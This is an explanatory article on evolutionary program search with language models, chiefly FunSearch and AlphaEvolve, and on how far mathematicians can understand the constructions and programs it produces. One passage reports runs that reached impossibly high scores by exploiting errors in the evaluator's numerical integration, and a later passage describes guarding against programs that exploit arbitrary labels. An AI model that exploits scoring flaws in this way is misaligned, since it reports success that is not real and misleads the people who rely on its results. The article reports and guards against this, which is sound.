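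Herrmann and Pallez also point out that hardly anyone seems to have learned from these rules. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but they found none that built on the rules. Later work mostly evolved new ones. This may be because the code is hard to learn from, or because few people care about packing items from these particular distributions.

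Herrmann and Pallez suspect the latter. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the distributions as well studied, but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing with either one. Most earlier theory assumes that the packer doesn't know the distribution, or that uniform sizes start at zero, so that small items can fill small gaps. Best fit was easy to beat here because it makes no use of the minimum size. A person who had looked for a better rule for this data might have found one quickly.

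But nobody seems to have looked, or at least published the answer. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. That knowledge came from FunSearch, but they would have had it even if FunSearch's rules had been unreadable.

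## Programs that search for a construction instead of stating it

In most of the mathematical problems given to AlphaEvolve, people want only a construction, and the program is a means of finding it, whereas people who use a bin-packing rule need the rule itself. For these mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve usually outputs a program that searches for a good construction within a time limit, along with the best construction found. Georgiev and colleagues used this search mode by default when they wanted good constructions and "did not care about their interpretability and generalizability".

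### Getting more from each model call

A language model takes seconds or longer to write a program, while a computer can often test a construction in a fraction of a millisecond. If each program states one construction, a run with a few thousand model calls tests only a few thousand constructions. An ordinary local search can test that many almost instantly, and when scoring is this fast, choosing better candidates may not compensate for testing so few.

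In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They asked AlphaEvolve for the function directly, so each model call produced one candidate. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also make and score thousands of variants using a fixed set of simple transformations. This worked badly, and they blame their decision to impose a search method on the system. The runs also kept ending in highly irregular functions whose impossibly high scores came from errors in the evaluator's numerical integration.

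In search mode, the language model writes programs that search for a construction. Each program receives the best construction found so far and a time budget, say 100 seconds. It tries to improve the construction and returns the best one it finds, and that construction's score becomes the program's score. If testing one candidate takes a tenth of a millisecond, a program can try a million candidates in 100 seconds, and a few thousand programs can try billions.

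The kind of program that scores well changes during the run because every program starts from the best construction found so far. Broad exploration may work well at first, and small, problem-specific refinements later. The final construction often comes from a series of specialised programs, each of which improved on an earlier one's result.

### From a heuristic to a bound

One of the 67 problems, the first autocorrelation inequality, shows what such a search produces. Take a function $f$ that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

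$$(f*f)(t) = \int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx$$

If $f$ describes how likely a random number is to take each value, $f*f$ describes the sum of two such numbers. The problem is to find how evenly that sum can be spread out. More exactly, it is to find the largest constant $C$ such that the peak of $f*f$ is always at least $C$ times the square of the area under $f$. The answer matters for Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

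Any single function gives an upper bound on $C$. The search uses step functions, which are just lists of heights $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ on $n$ intervals of equal width. For these, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the bound as

$$\frac{2n \max_k (a*a)_k}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}, \qquad (a*a)_k = \sum_i a_i\, a_{k-i}$$

This formula is exact, so there is no integration error to exploit. A few small cases can be worked out by hand.

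| Heights | $a*a$ | Bound on $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 1.778 |
| 8, 4, 3 | 64, 64, 64, 24, 9 | 1.707 |
| 16, 8, 6, 5 | 256, 256, 256, 256, 116, 60, 25 | 1.672 |

From the second row on, the heights are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, a rule that makes the first $n$ entries of $a*a$ equal. With more steps, the bound falls toward π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured was the answer. The rule is easy to understand, but Georgiev and colleagues note that a numerical search with only ten steps beats π/2, and by 2010 such searches had reached 1.50992.

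A very simple improver for this problem, made up here for illustration, might look like this:

```python
def improve(heights, deadline):
    best = list(heights)
    while time.time() < deadline:
        trial = [max(0, h + random.gauss(0, 0.01)) for h in best]
        if bound(trial) < bound(best):
            best = trial
    return best
```

The program makes small random changes to all the heights and keeps the result if the bound improves. If it starts from two equal heights, it ends with one about twice the other, and which one is larger depends on the random numbers. The two-to-one ratio does not appear in the code. With a different `bound` function, the same lines would search for a different construction.

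The evolved programs are more specialised. According to *Is AlphaEvolve problem B.1 hard?*, AlphaEvolve's first record was a function with 600 steps that gave a bound of 1.5053. Georgiev and colleagues then told the system about a known method that picks a promising direction in which to change the steps' heights and moves the best distance in that direction. The programs it evolved next used "cubic backtracking", a way of choosing how far to move, and lowered the bound to 1.5032. With a small language model, the calls needed to beat the older record cost a few dollars.

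The resulting functions are highly irregular, with no visible rule like the one in the table. Others have still built on them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports that another system reached 1.50314 by refining AlphaEvolve's function, and then improves the bound to 1.50286 with a function of 30,000 steps. These results don't show how close the bound is to the true constant. The best published lower bound cited by Georgiev and colleagues is 1.28, and a single construction can't raise it because a lower bound must hold for every possible function.

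### Understanding the process and understanding the object

A person can understand a search program's process, meaning how it gets from one candidate to a better one, without understanding the object it finds. Understanding the object means knowing what pattern the construction has and why it scores well. The improver above has an easily understood process, but a reader learns nothing from it about good step functions.

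Knowing how a search works can be useful in itself. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) divides the search into three evolved functions, which create a starting point, improve it locally, and disturb it to escape dead ends. Because people knew what each function was for, they could scale up one of the resulting programs by hand and set a new record on a related problem.

Recreating the object may require the earlier programs in the chain, their random seeds and the constructions they passed on, as well as the final program. Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* includes the prompts, evaluators, starting programs and final programs for many of the 67 problems. But a final program that scored well by improving an already excellent construction might do poorly if it started from a flat one.

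FunSearch's cap set programs also gave their answer indirectly, because the greedy procedure has to run before anyone can see the set. But that procedure is short, fixed and deterministic, so the same priority function always gives the same set. The function also has to contain whatever distinguishes a good set from a bad one, which is why its use of positions could reveal a symmetry. In search mode, that information can be entirely in the list of numbers passed from one program to the next.

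Georgiev and colleagues concede that programs from search mode are hard to interpret, but they reply that the final object "remains a well-defined mathematical entity for us to study". How much this helps depends on the object.

### A formula that search was unlikely to find

The second autocorrelation inequality is a case where studying the record objects seems to have helped little. It concerns the ratio

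$$R(f) = \frac{\int (f*f)^2}{\left(\int f*f\right)\,\max (f*f)}$$

which can't exceed 1. The ratio is high when $f*f$ has nearly the same height wherever it isn't close to zero. A single flat step gives a triangle and a ratio of 2/3. The problem is to find the smallest upper limit that holds for every $f$, so each construction gives a lower bound on that limit.

| Date | Found with AlphaEvolve | Steps | Lower bound |
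|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | No | 20 | 0.8892 |
| May 2025 | Yes | 50 | 0.8962 |
| June 2025 | No | 575 | 0.9016 |
| August 2025 | No | 2,399 | 0.9414 |
| November 2025 | Yes | 50,000 | 0.9610 |

*Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić, 2026) gives these figures and lists later records up to 0.9637. Georgiev and colleagues describe their 50,000-step function as highly irregular and difficult even to plot. They correctly expected that more steps would raise the bound, but they couldn't tell from the numbers where the improvement would end. An earlier, tentative conjecture put the limit below 1.

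Crmarić and colleagues proved in November 2026 that the limit is exactly 1. They give a formula for a step function $f_m$ for every whole number $m \ge 2$. The guarantee they prove for its ratio implies that

$$R(f_m) > 1 - \frac{2}{m}$$

so the ratio approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

The autoconvolution of $f_m$ has many separate plateaus of almost equal height, which together contain nearly all of its area. Products of the numbers 1, 1/2, 3/8 and so on make the plateaus flat, as they do for $a*a$ in the earlier table. A reader can therefore predict how well the function will perform and understand why.

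For $m = 1000$, the formula guarantees a ratio above 0.99, but the function has more than $10^{10^{26}}$ steps. Crmarić and colleagues conclude that numerical searches were unlikely to find such examples. They found the proof through months of chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT models and then simplified it. A version in the proof language Lean confirms the theorem. The models had access to sketches of a construction for a similar problem. The account of how they found the proof doesn't mention ideas from the record step functions.

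### Tables for multiplying matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is also a list of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of one number by another. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If you treat a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks, you can apply his method twice, which takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

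All these methods have the same form. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the entries of the two matrices, each multiplication has the form

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_{ir}\, a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{jr}\, b_j\Big)$$

and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products, $c_k = \sum_r w_{kr}\, m_r$. A method is therefore three tables of coefficients. With 16 entries per matrix and 48 products, they contain $3 \times 16 \times 48 = 2{,}304$ numbers. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the search for such tables as splitting a three-dimensional array into as few simple pieces as possible, with one piece for each multiplication.

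AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation program that adjusts the coefficients step by step to reduce the error, and evolved that program rather than the tables themselves. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and rewarded it for finding methods that need fewer multiplications. Rounding the coefficients then gave an exact method.

Anyone can check the result by confirming that $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations hold, and can use the tables to multiply matrices without understanding why they work. But the optimisation code shows only how to search for the coefficients. Strassen's count of 49 multiplications comes from applying his 2-by-2 method twice, while the tables come with no comparably short explanation of why 48 are enough.

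### What Tao learned from the Kakeya constructions

The arithmetic Kakeya problem gives the best support for the view that people can learn from the object alone. It concerns a set of pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ with at most $M$ different values of $x$, at most $M$ of $y$, and at most $M$ of the sum $x+y$. The question is how many different values of $x-y$ there can be.

For example, take the six ordered pairs $(x, y)$ of different numbers from 0, 1 and 3. They have three values of $x$, three values of $y$ and three sums (1, 3 and 4), but six different differences. Since $6 \approx 3^{1.63}$, any general limit of the form $M^C$ on the number of differences needs an exponent $C$ of at least 1.63. Better constructions raise this lower bound to about 1.779, and *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) lowers the upper bound to about 1.8263. Such upper bounds limit how small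 a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, which is the subject of the Kakeya conjecture.

AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound of 1.779 only in the eighth decimal place. It made a larger improvement on a version of the problem that also limits the number of values of $x+2y$, raising the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668. *4-slope Kakeya-type sum-difference constant* lists a further improvement to 1.67471 in 2026.

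Georgiev and colleagues got the more useful result when they asked for code that would handle hundreds of versions of the problem at once. The constructions were probability distributions over pairs, and entropy, a measure of how spread out a random quantity is, replaced the number of values. When they plotted the distributions, many looked like bell curves on a grid.

Terence Tao, one of the researchers, followed this up. Tao (2025), in *Sum-difference exponents for boundedly many slopes, and rational complexity*, considers what happens when $x + \frac{a}{b}y$ replaces the difference $x-y$, for a fraction $a/b$ in lowest terms. AlphaEvolve's scores suggested that the exponent approaches 2 very slowly as $a$ and $b$ grow. They lay near the curve

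$$2 - \frac{0.16}{\log(|a|+|b|)}$$

on which squaring $|a|+|b|$ only halves the distance to 2. The data were rough, because each construction gave only a lower bound on the exponent. But the bell shape suggested how to prove a lower bound of this form. Tao then proved a matching upper bound with existing methods, so the exponent lies between

$$2 - \frac{c_2}{\log(2+|a|+|b|)} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - \frac{c_1}{\log(2+|a|+|b|)}$$

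for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Tao writes that experiments with AI suggested some of the results but that the arguments are "completely human-generated". The clues came from the shapes of the distributions and the trend in their scores, not from the search code. They also came from comparing many related constructions, whereas the records for the autocorrelation problems are single functions. The pattern is only approximate, because Tao found numerically that bell curves do well but are not exactly the best possible distributions.

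## Programs that state one construction for every size

In the arithmetic Kakeya problem, Tao had to spot a pattern across many separate constructions. AlphaEvolve can also search for the pattern itself. In what Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode, the user asks for a single program that takes the problem size *n* and outputs a construction for that size. The evaluator runs the program on many values of *n*, scales the scores so that large and small sizes are comparable, and averages them.

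### Scoring one program on many sizes

A program that scores well across the whole range of sizes usually has to compute its construction from a rule. Storing a separate answer for each size soon becomes impractical. For example, one of the constructions below has 266,501 points when the size is 101. Running a new search for each size also fails when some sizes are too large to search within the time limit.

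Georgiev and colleagues tested this on an old puzzle that asks how far a stack of *n* blocks, each of width 1, can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right)$$

so with four blocks, the top one can already lie completely beyond the edge. They gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code without mentioning blocks. Its first good program worked out each position from the average position of the blocks above. A later version replaced this calculation with the formula, which makes the program easier to predict because a reader can see how far the stack will lean. The puzzle is famous, though, so the language model may have recognised it anyway.

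The prompt can also show the model the best constructions so far. Georgiev and colleagues had the impression, from several problems, that programs were more general and easier to interpret when the prompt showed only the constructions for small *n*, but they give no side-by-side measurements. They think this "less is more" approach encourages more fundamental ideas. It may also help that patterns are easier to spot in small examples. The programs are still scored on large sizes.

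A rule may work only for the kinds of sizes that are scored. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to cover an *n*-by-*n* grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple method takes $2n-2$ tiles. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, which for $n = 36$ means 45 tiles instead of 70. The prompt specified a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those, and its results for other sizes were inconsistent. Some of its programs produced the right tilings without identifying the principle behind them.

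Even results at large test sizes can be misleading. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of numbers with few different sums and few different products, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. With primes around a billion, its sets slightly beat the result that the known method approaches as the primes grow. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, worked out how the program built them. People then studied the construction and concluded that the advantage would disappear as the primes grew, which kept them from announcing a false improvement.

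As a further safeguard, the evaluator in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) ran each program on several randomly relabelled copies of the same problem and usually scored it by the worst result, so a program gained little by exploiting arbitrary labels. These experiments led to conjectures, and Bérczi stresses that the approach "does not replace proof".

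### Kakeya sets: from a program to a formal proof

Kakeya sets provide the most complete example of going from a program to a proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points in a grid that contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. The grid's coordinates run from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. A line starts at some point and repeats the same step until it returns to the start.

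For $p = 3$ in two dimensions, this is the nine-point grid from the cap set problem. It has four directions, with three parallel lines in each. Any two points lie on at most two of the three lines in each direction, so deleting them leaves at least one line intact in every direction, and the other seven points form a Kakeya set. Deleting three points never works, because in some direction they lie on three different lines.

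Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode to look for constructions that work for many primes. One of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional sets works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let $S$ be the set of squares in this arithmetic, including 0, and let $g = (p-1)/4$. The main part of the set consists of all points $(x, y, z)$ for which

$$y + x^2 + g + z \quad\text{and}\quad y + x^2 + g - z$$

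are both in $S$. Two smaller pieces lie in the plane $x = 0$. They are the points where $y + z^2$ is in $S$, and the line of points $(0, y, 0)$.

A little school algebra shows why this is a Kakeya set. Take any direction $(1, b, c)$ and follow a line in that direction from the point $(0, y_0, z_0)$. After $t$ steps, the two expressions are

$$t^2 + (b+c)t + (y_0 + g + z_0) \quad\text{and}\quad t^2 + (b-c)t + (y_0 + g - z_0)$$

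One can choose $y_0$ and $z_0$ so that these equal $\left(t + \frac{b+c}{2}\right)^2$ and $\left(t + \frac{b-c}{2}\right)^2$. Both are then squares at every step, so the whole line is in the set. The same method works for the first of the smaller pieces, and the line $(0, y, 0)$ provides the one missing direction. The argument works for any value of $g$, which affects only how many points the pieces share.

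To find the exact size of such sets, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think and asked for a formula with a proof. For this set, the size is

$$\frac14 p^3 + \frac78 p^2 - \frac18$$

They compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For $p = 5$, this formula gives 53 of the 125 points. The main part contains 45 of them, because there are five values of $x$ and three possible squares for each of the two expressions. In one case, they also used AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, to turn Deep Think's argument into a Lean proof. This worked because the argument, though long, was elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed.

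The improvement is small. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms and an error of order $p$, and a general lower bound shows that no construction can have a smaller first term. The Lean proof verifies the result, but the construction is understandable because its two conditions are simple. A reader who thinks of completing the square can see from them why the set contains a line in every direction.

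In four dimensions, many of the methods that had worked in three stopped working. AlphaEvolve still found a construction, again for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with size

$$\frac18 p^4 + \frac{19}{32}p^3 + \frac{11}{16}p^2 + O(p^{3/2})$$

where the last term stands for an error that grows no faster than a multiple of $p^{3/2}$. Deep Think's proof explained this unusual term by connecting the count to elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations whose number of solutions varies irregularly from prime to prime. Nobody would have learned that from the program.

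The connection also made the result harder to check. Without an exact formula, Georgiev and colleagues couldn't compare the claimed size with the actual counts. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, as they did for a similar construction in five dimensions.

When Georgiev and colleagues looked more closely at the four-dimensional construction, they found it was close to one already in the literature. After a trivial change of variables, the two match exactly outside a three-dimensional part of the grid and are fairly similar inside it. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, although it could have been in the language model's training data. Much of the explanation for why the new set works was therefore already available.

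### Nikodym sets: a simpler idea gives a better bound

A Nikodym set must instead contain, for every point in the grid, all the other points on some line through that point. The point itself need not be in the set. In the nine-point grid, deleting the four-point cap set from earlier leaves a Nikodym set of five points. For (0,0), for example, the set contains (1,2) and (2,1), the other two points on a line through (0,0).

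For $p = 3$, a Nikodym set can be smaller than any Kakeya set. But in large two-dimensional grids, the smallest Kakeya sets take up about half of the grid, while Nikodym sets take up nearly all of it. Mathematicians expect Nikodym sets to fill nearly all of the grid in higher dimensions too, so the question is how many points one can remove from the full grid and still have a Nikodym set.

*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how people and AI systems took turns working on these constructions. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve removed the eight surfaces $z = x^i y$, for nonzero $i$ from −4 to 4. Each surface has about $p^2$ points, and numerical results suggested that the remaining points, about $p^3 - 8p^2$ of them, form a Nikodym set. The surfaces have degree up to five, and Georgiev and colleagues report that they were hard for Deep Think to analyse.

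Deep Think then let the number of surfaces grow and estimated how many one could remove. The argument also covers grids with $q$ values per coordinate, where $q$ is a power of a prime. In $d$ dimensions, about $q^{d-1}$ lines pass through each point. If a line misses each surface with probability $\delta$, it should miss all $k$ of them with probability $\delta^k$. Some line through a typical point should therefore survive as long as

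$$\delta^k q^{d-1} > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad k < \frac{(d-1)\log q}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

A line meets a surface of degree $D$ wherever a certain polynomial of degree $D$ is zero. The chance that a typical such polynomial has no zeros is 1/2 for degree 2 and 1/3 for degree 3, and it approaches $1/e \approx 0.37$ as the degree grows. Deep Think used $1/e$, which allows $(d-1)\log q$ surfaces.

People who inspected this argument noticed that removing the same number of points completely at random works just as well, which is easy to prove, so by this estimate complicated surfaces have no advantage. But they also noticed that surfaces of degree 2 should do better, because 1/2 is the highest of these probabilities.

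Deep Think found an obstacle. If a point lies on a removed quadratic surface, almost every line through it meets that surface again, because a quadratic with one zero usually has another. Deep Think suggested that the method could not go beyond two surfaces. Tao got around this by putting back a small random share of the removed points and repairing the few remaining failures one by one. He could not prove that the full number of quadratic surfaces works, so he removed fewer surfaces and took out some more points at random. The table compares the options in three dimensions.

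| Points removed | Number, as a multiple of $q^2 \log q$ | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 2 | Proved |
| Surfaces of higher degree | 2 | Deep Think's estimate |
| Quadratic surfaces and random points | 2.44 | Proved for odd $q$ |
| Quadratic surfaces | 2.89 | Conjecture |

Tao says that no computer-assisted method produced the theorem directly but that the explorations were "instrumental" in finding it. AlphaEvolve contributed the idea of removing surfaces, and Deep Think's estimate gave a reason why that might work. People then found the better bound because they understood the estimate well enough to see that simpler surfaces should do better. This is not apparent from the evolved program, since nearly all its surfaces have the wrong degree and only those with $i = 1$ and $i = -1$ are quadratic.

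In two dimensions, when $q$ is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew Nikodym sets that leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that $q^{3/2}$ was possible, but not how, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number. It eventually matched the known result by removing parallel parabolas. Tao wrote a proof for a simplified version, and Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction.

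### What carries over from one size to another

FunSearch programs can also work for sizes not used in training. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, using an open version of FunSearch that they released for mathematicians. Their main test problem was to choose as many points as possible from an *n*-by-*n* grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, where three equally spaced points on a line also count as an isosceles triangle. As with cap sets, a greedy procedure added points in the order given by an evolved priority function.

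The researchers evolved functions on small grids for 30 minutes each and then ran them on larger ones. All of the functions beat random priorities, even on grids much larger than those used in training. A function evolved only on 9-by-9 grids found 46 points on a 32-by-32 grid, where the maximum is 56. Scoring functions on many sizes did not improve the results, so using a wide range of sizes does not always produce a more general rule.

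When the researchers plotted the priorities, they saw that the functions gave higher priority to points near the edge. They explain that this helps because points near the edge tend to be farther apart, and larger distances are less likely to be equal. Ellenberg and colleagues got the idea from pictures of the output, not from the code. They call it obvious in hindsight, but admit that it hadn't occurred to them until they saw what machine learning methods produced.

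They then wrote a function that ranks points only by their distance from the centre. It did almost as well as the one evolved on 9-by-9 grids, but the small gap suggests that the evolved function had also picked up something else.

To look for it, the researchers joined opposite sides of the grid so that there was no edge. The evolved functions kept a small advantage over random priorities, and this time scoring on many sizes did help. The researchers write that something carries over to much larger grids, but "we are not sure what it is," even though the programs were short and worked at many sizes.

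### A general construction that mathematicians could explain

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) studies permutations, the possible orders of *n* items. The Bruhat order ranks some permutations above others, and an interval consists of all the permutations between two given ones. The researchers wanted pairs of permutations with a large *d*-invariant, a number that loosely measures how complicated the interval between them is. Their own best pairs had *d*-invariants of $2n-4$ for even *n* and $2n-5$ for odd *n*.

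The researchers began with FunSearch, at a total cost of about $10. A program evolved for $n = 11$ reached 17 but did badly at $n = 13$. Another run started from that program and reached 21 at $n = 13$ by changing `n // 3` to `n // 4` in one place. The old expression equals 3 at $n = 11$, and the new one equals 3 at $n = 13$. The researchers tried different values by hand and found that 3 seemed to work best for every *n*, which gave $2n-5$. This was easy to test because the code was short, but the result was no better than what they already had.

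AlphaEvolve then ran overnight in generalizer mode, with scores averaged over all sizes from 10 to 50. The prompt told it to look for a general construction because search would not help at large sizes. The resulting program was long, and much of it did nothing useful. But its results grew faster than any fixed multiple of *n*, and when *n* was a power of 2, they followed the formula

$$d = m\,2^{m-1} \quad\text{for } n = 2^m$$

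For $n = 32$, this is 80, compared with 60 for the earlier pairs. For $n = 1{,}024$, it is 5,120 instead of 2,044.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the program had about 50 lines, and Ellenberg realised that it shrank to about five when *n* was a power of 2. What remained was a simple rule. Write each position in binary and reverse the digits. For eight items, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The eight positions give the permutation

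0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7

and the second permutation of the pair is the same list backwards. The researchers had already found this pair for eight items but hadn't noticed the binary pattern. They saw it only when they had a program that worked for longer binary numbers too.

Within a few days, they could explain why the construction works. A permutation can be drawn as a square grid with one mark in each row and column, and the grid can be cut into $2^m$ equal rectangles whose sides are powers of 2. The interval contains exactly the permutations with one mark in every rectangle, whatever the rectangles' shape. For four items, this means one mark in each quadrant, which is true of 16 of the 24 permutations.

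A rectangle twice as large then contains two marks, which either rise or fall from left to right. There are $m\,2^{m-1}$ of these larger rectangles, and Ellenberg and colleagues proved that each combination of rising and falling pairs belongs to exactly one permutation in the interval. The interval therefore has the structure of a hypercube, with one dimension for each larger rectangle. Its dimension is at least half the largest possible.

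The researchers had asked for a large *d*-invariant, not a hypercube. The program produced the two permutations, but the researchers learned what these were by looking only at sizes that are powers of 2. They then learned why the permutations work by proving what lies between them.

The scoring had made that first step harder because averaging over all sizes penalised the version that was easiest to explain, which reverses binary digits directly. The logs include earlier AlphaEvolve programs of this kind, but they performed badly at sizes other than powers of 2, and none of them was an ancestor of the final program. The researchers suggest giving a program credit at each *n* for its best result at any size up to *n*, which is legitimate because the largest possible *d*-invariant never falls as *n* grows.

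The researchers acknowledge that FunSearch's 512-point cap set may have no comparable explanation. The cap set is a single object, while the binary rule gave them a precise statement about infinitely many sizes, which they could try to prove.

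## What evolution leaves in the code

Both the packing rule c12 and the program behind the hypercube construction contain code that does nothing useful. Such code builds up during evolution because the evaluator scores each program as a whole. If a language model makes five changes in one edit and one of them raises the score, the other four usually stay too, so the program may contain lines that are easy to read but serve no purpose.

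Useless code in evolved programs is a problem older than language models. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which evolved machine learning methods from basic mathematical operations, shows raw code in which one instruction fills a variable with random numbers to no effect. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that its evolved programs became about three times shorter when software removed every statement the output didn't depend on. The removed statements had helped the search by letting several small changes combine into a larger one.

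Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Meta-SR* that language models tend to write overly long and intricate code during evolution. Redundant logic builds up, and progress can stall.

### What changes during a run

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026). They recorded 121 runs of four program search systems, including OpenEvolve, with five language models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten competitive-programming problems in C++. Each run had 100 steps, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

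On the mathematical tasks, the best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the competitive-programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, both counts stayed near their original levels.

The researchers sorted the edits into nine types, such as changing a constant, removing a component or replacing a core part of the algorithm. A language model labelled every edit, and about two thirds got more than one label. To check the labels, the first author labelled 200 edits from three runs without seeing the model's labels. The two sets matched exactly for 74.5% of these edits. Average agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check failed for one type, adding or removing an external software library.

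Changing constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a higher score were 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same calculation faster, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. The figure for edits involving an external library was 3.58, but it is based on only 104 edits, identified by the label that failed the check. Changes to constants also contributed, since they were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

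Most edits make several changes at once, so it is often unclear which one helped. In one run, the task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. A single edit deleted the last phase of the search and changed four constants, and the score rose by 0.067. The edit alone doesn't show which of these changes, or which combination, raised the score.

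### Deleted lines that come back

While reading the edits, Pelleriti and colleagues noticed that programs kept regaining lines they had lost. To check this, they compared every added line with the lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had been deleted before, and they typically returned five steps after the deletion. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

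One program contained the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`, and the next edit changed the number to 0.99988. A few steps later the search restored the old line, then deleted it and restored it again. The number in such a program may just be the one that happened to be there when the run stopped.

According to an appendix, the 30% figure includes lines that differ from deleted ones only in their numbers, and also counts changes to comments or spacing, although the researchers describe the returning lines as identical to deleted ones. Part of the rise over time is expected, because new lines have a growing number of deleted lines to match.

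The way the model edits code affects how often it brings back old code with different numbers. On one task, lines that did this made up 20% of the code changes when DeepSeek's reasoning model replied with edits, as AlphaEvolve's models do for longer programs, and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time.

### Replaying and retuning

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the exact program. For each of 36 notable points in the runs, mostly new best scores, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, and almost none were identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

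The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible even though the programs are not. However, the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. In a case labelled "parent-revert", the replays reached 96% of the original score, apparently by going back to the program that the edit had improved. Still, the same prompt could clearly have produced many other wordings of an evolved program.

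The retuning experiment asked how much of a run's progress people could get by adjusting numbers alone. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs. For each one, a language model picked up to eight constants and a range for each. A standard method called Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings, then tried 24 combinations and left the rest of the code unchanged. They define the tuning gap as

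$$\Delta = f_{\text{evo}} - f_{\text{tuned}}$$

where $f_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score the whole run reached and $f_{\text{tuned}}$ is the best score from tuning the earlier program. A positive gap means that evolution found something tuning could not supply.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, made no difference to eight and made six worse. Scores could fall because the 24 trials did not have to include the original settings. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the run, and 13 matched or beat it, so tuning alone recovered all of the later gain for those 13. The median tuned score was 0.025 above the run's final best. In the most extreme case, the run ended at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

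This applies to the later part of a run on mathematical tasks. Programs from the middle of a run already contained whatever structure evolution had found by then, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning could have replaced the early steps. But it does show that the constants in an evolved program are often not the best ones for that program.

### Which lines carry the result

Some constants do matter. FunSearch's program for permutations improved when `n // 3` became `n // 4`, and the mathematicians learned something by asking why. The difficulty is to tell such constants from the rest. This packing rule is made up for illustration:

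```python
def score(item, gap):
    s = 1 / (1 + 0.37 * gap)    # prefer tight fits
    if gap > 0.62 * item:       # discourage wasteful bins
        s *= 0.85
    if 0 < gap < 20:            # avoid gaps that are hard to fill
        s -= 1
    return s
```

The rule works in the same setting as c12, where no item is smaller than 20 and an empty bin is always available. As before, `gap` is the space that would be left in the bin.

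The first branch never changes a decision, because it lowers the scores only of emptier bins, which already lost to fuller ones. The constant 0.37 could be any positive number. All of the rule's departures from best fit come from the second branch. If a model had added both branches in one edit, the evaluator would have rewarded them together. Changing 0.85 to 1.2 would make the first branch affect decisions too, although it would look the same and could keep the same comment.

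A reader can work this out for a seven-line program with a little algebra. For a program of several hundred lines that runs a random search, the practical way to find out is to delete a part, run the program again and compare the scores. A reader also can't tell from the code alone whether the second branch saves any bins, because that depends on the items, as it did for c12.

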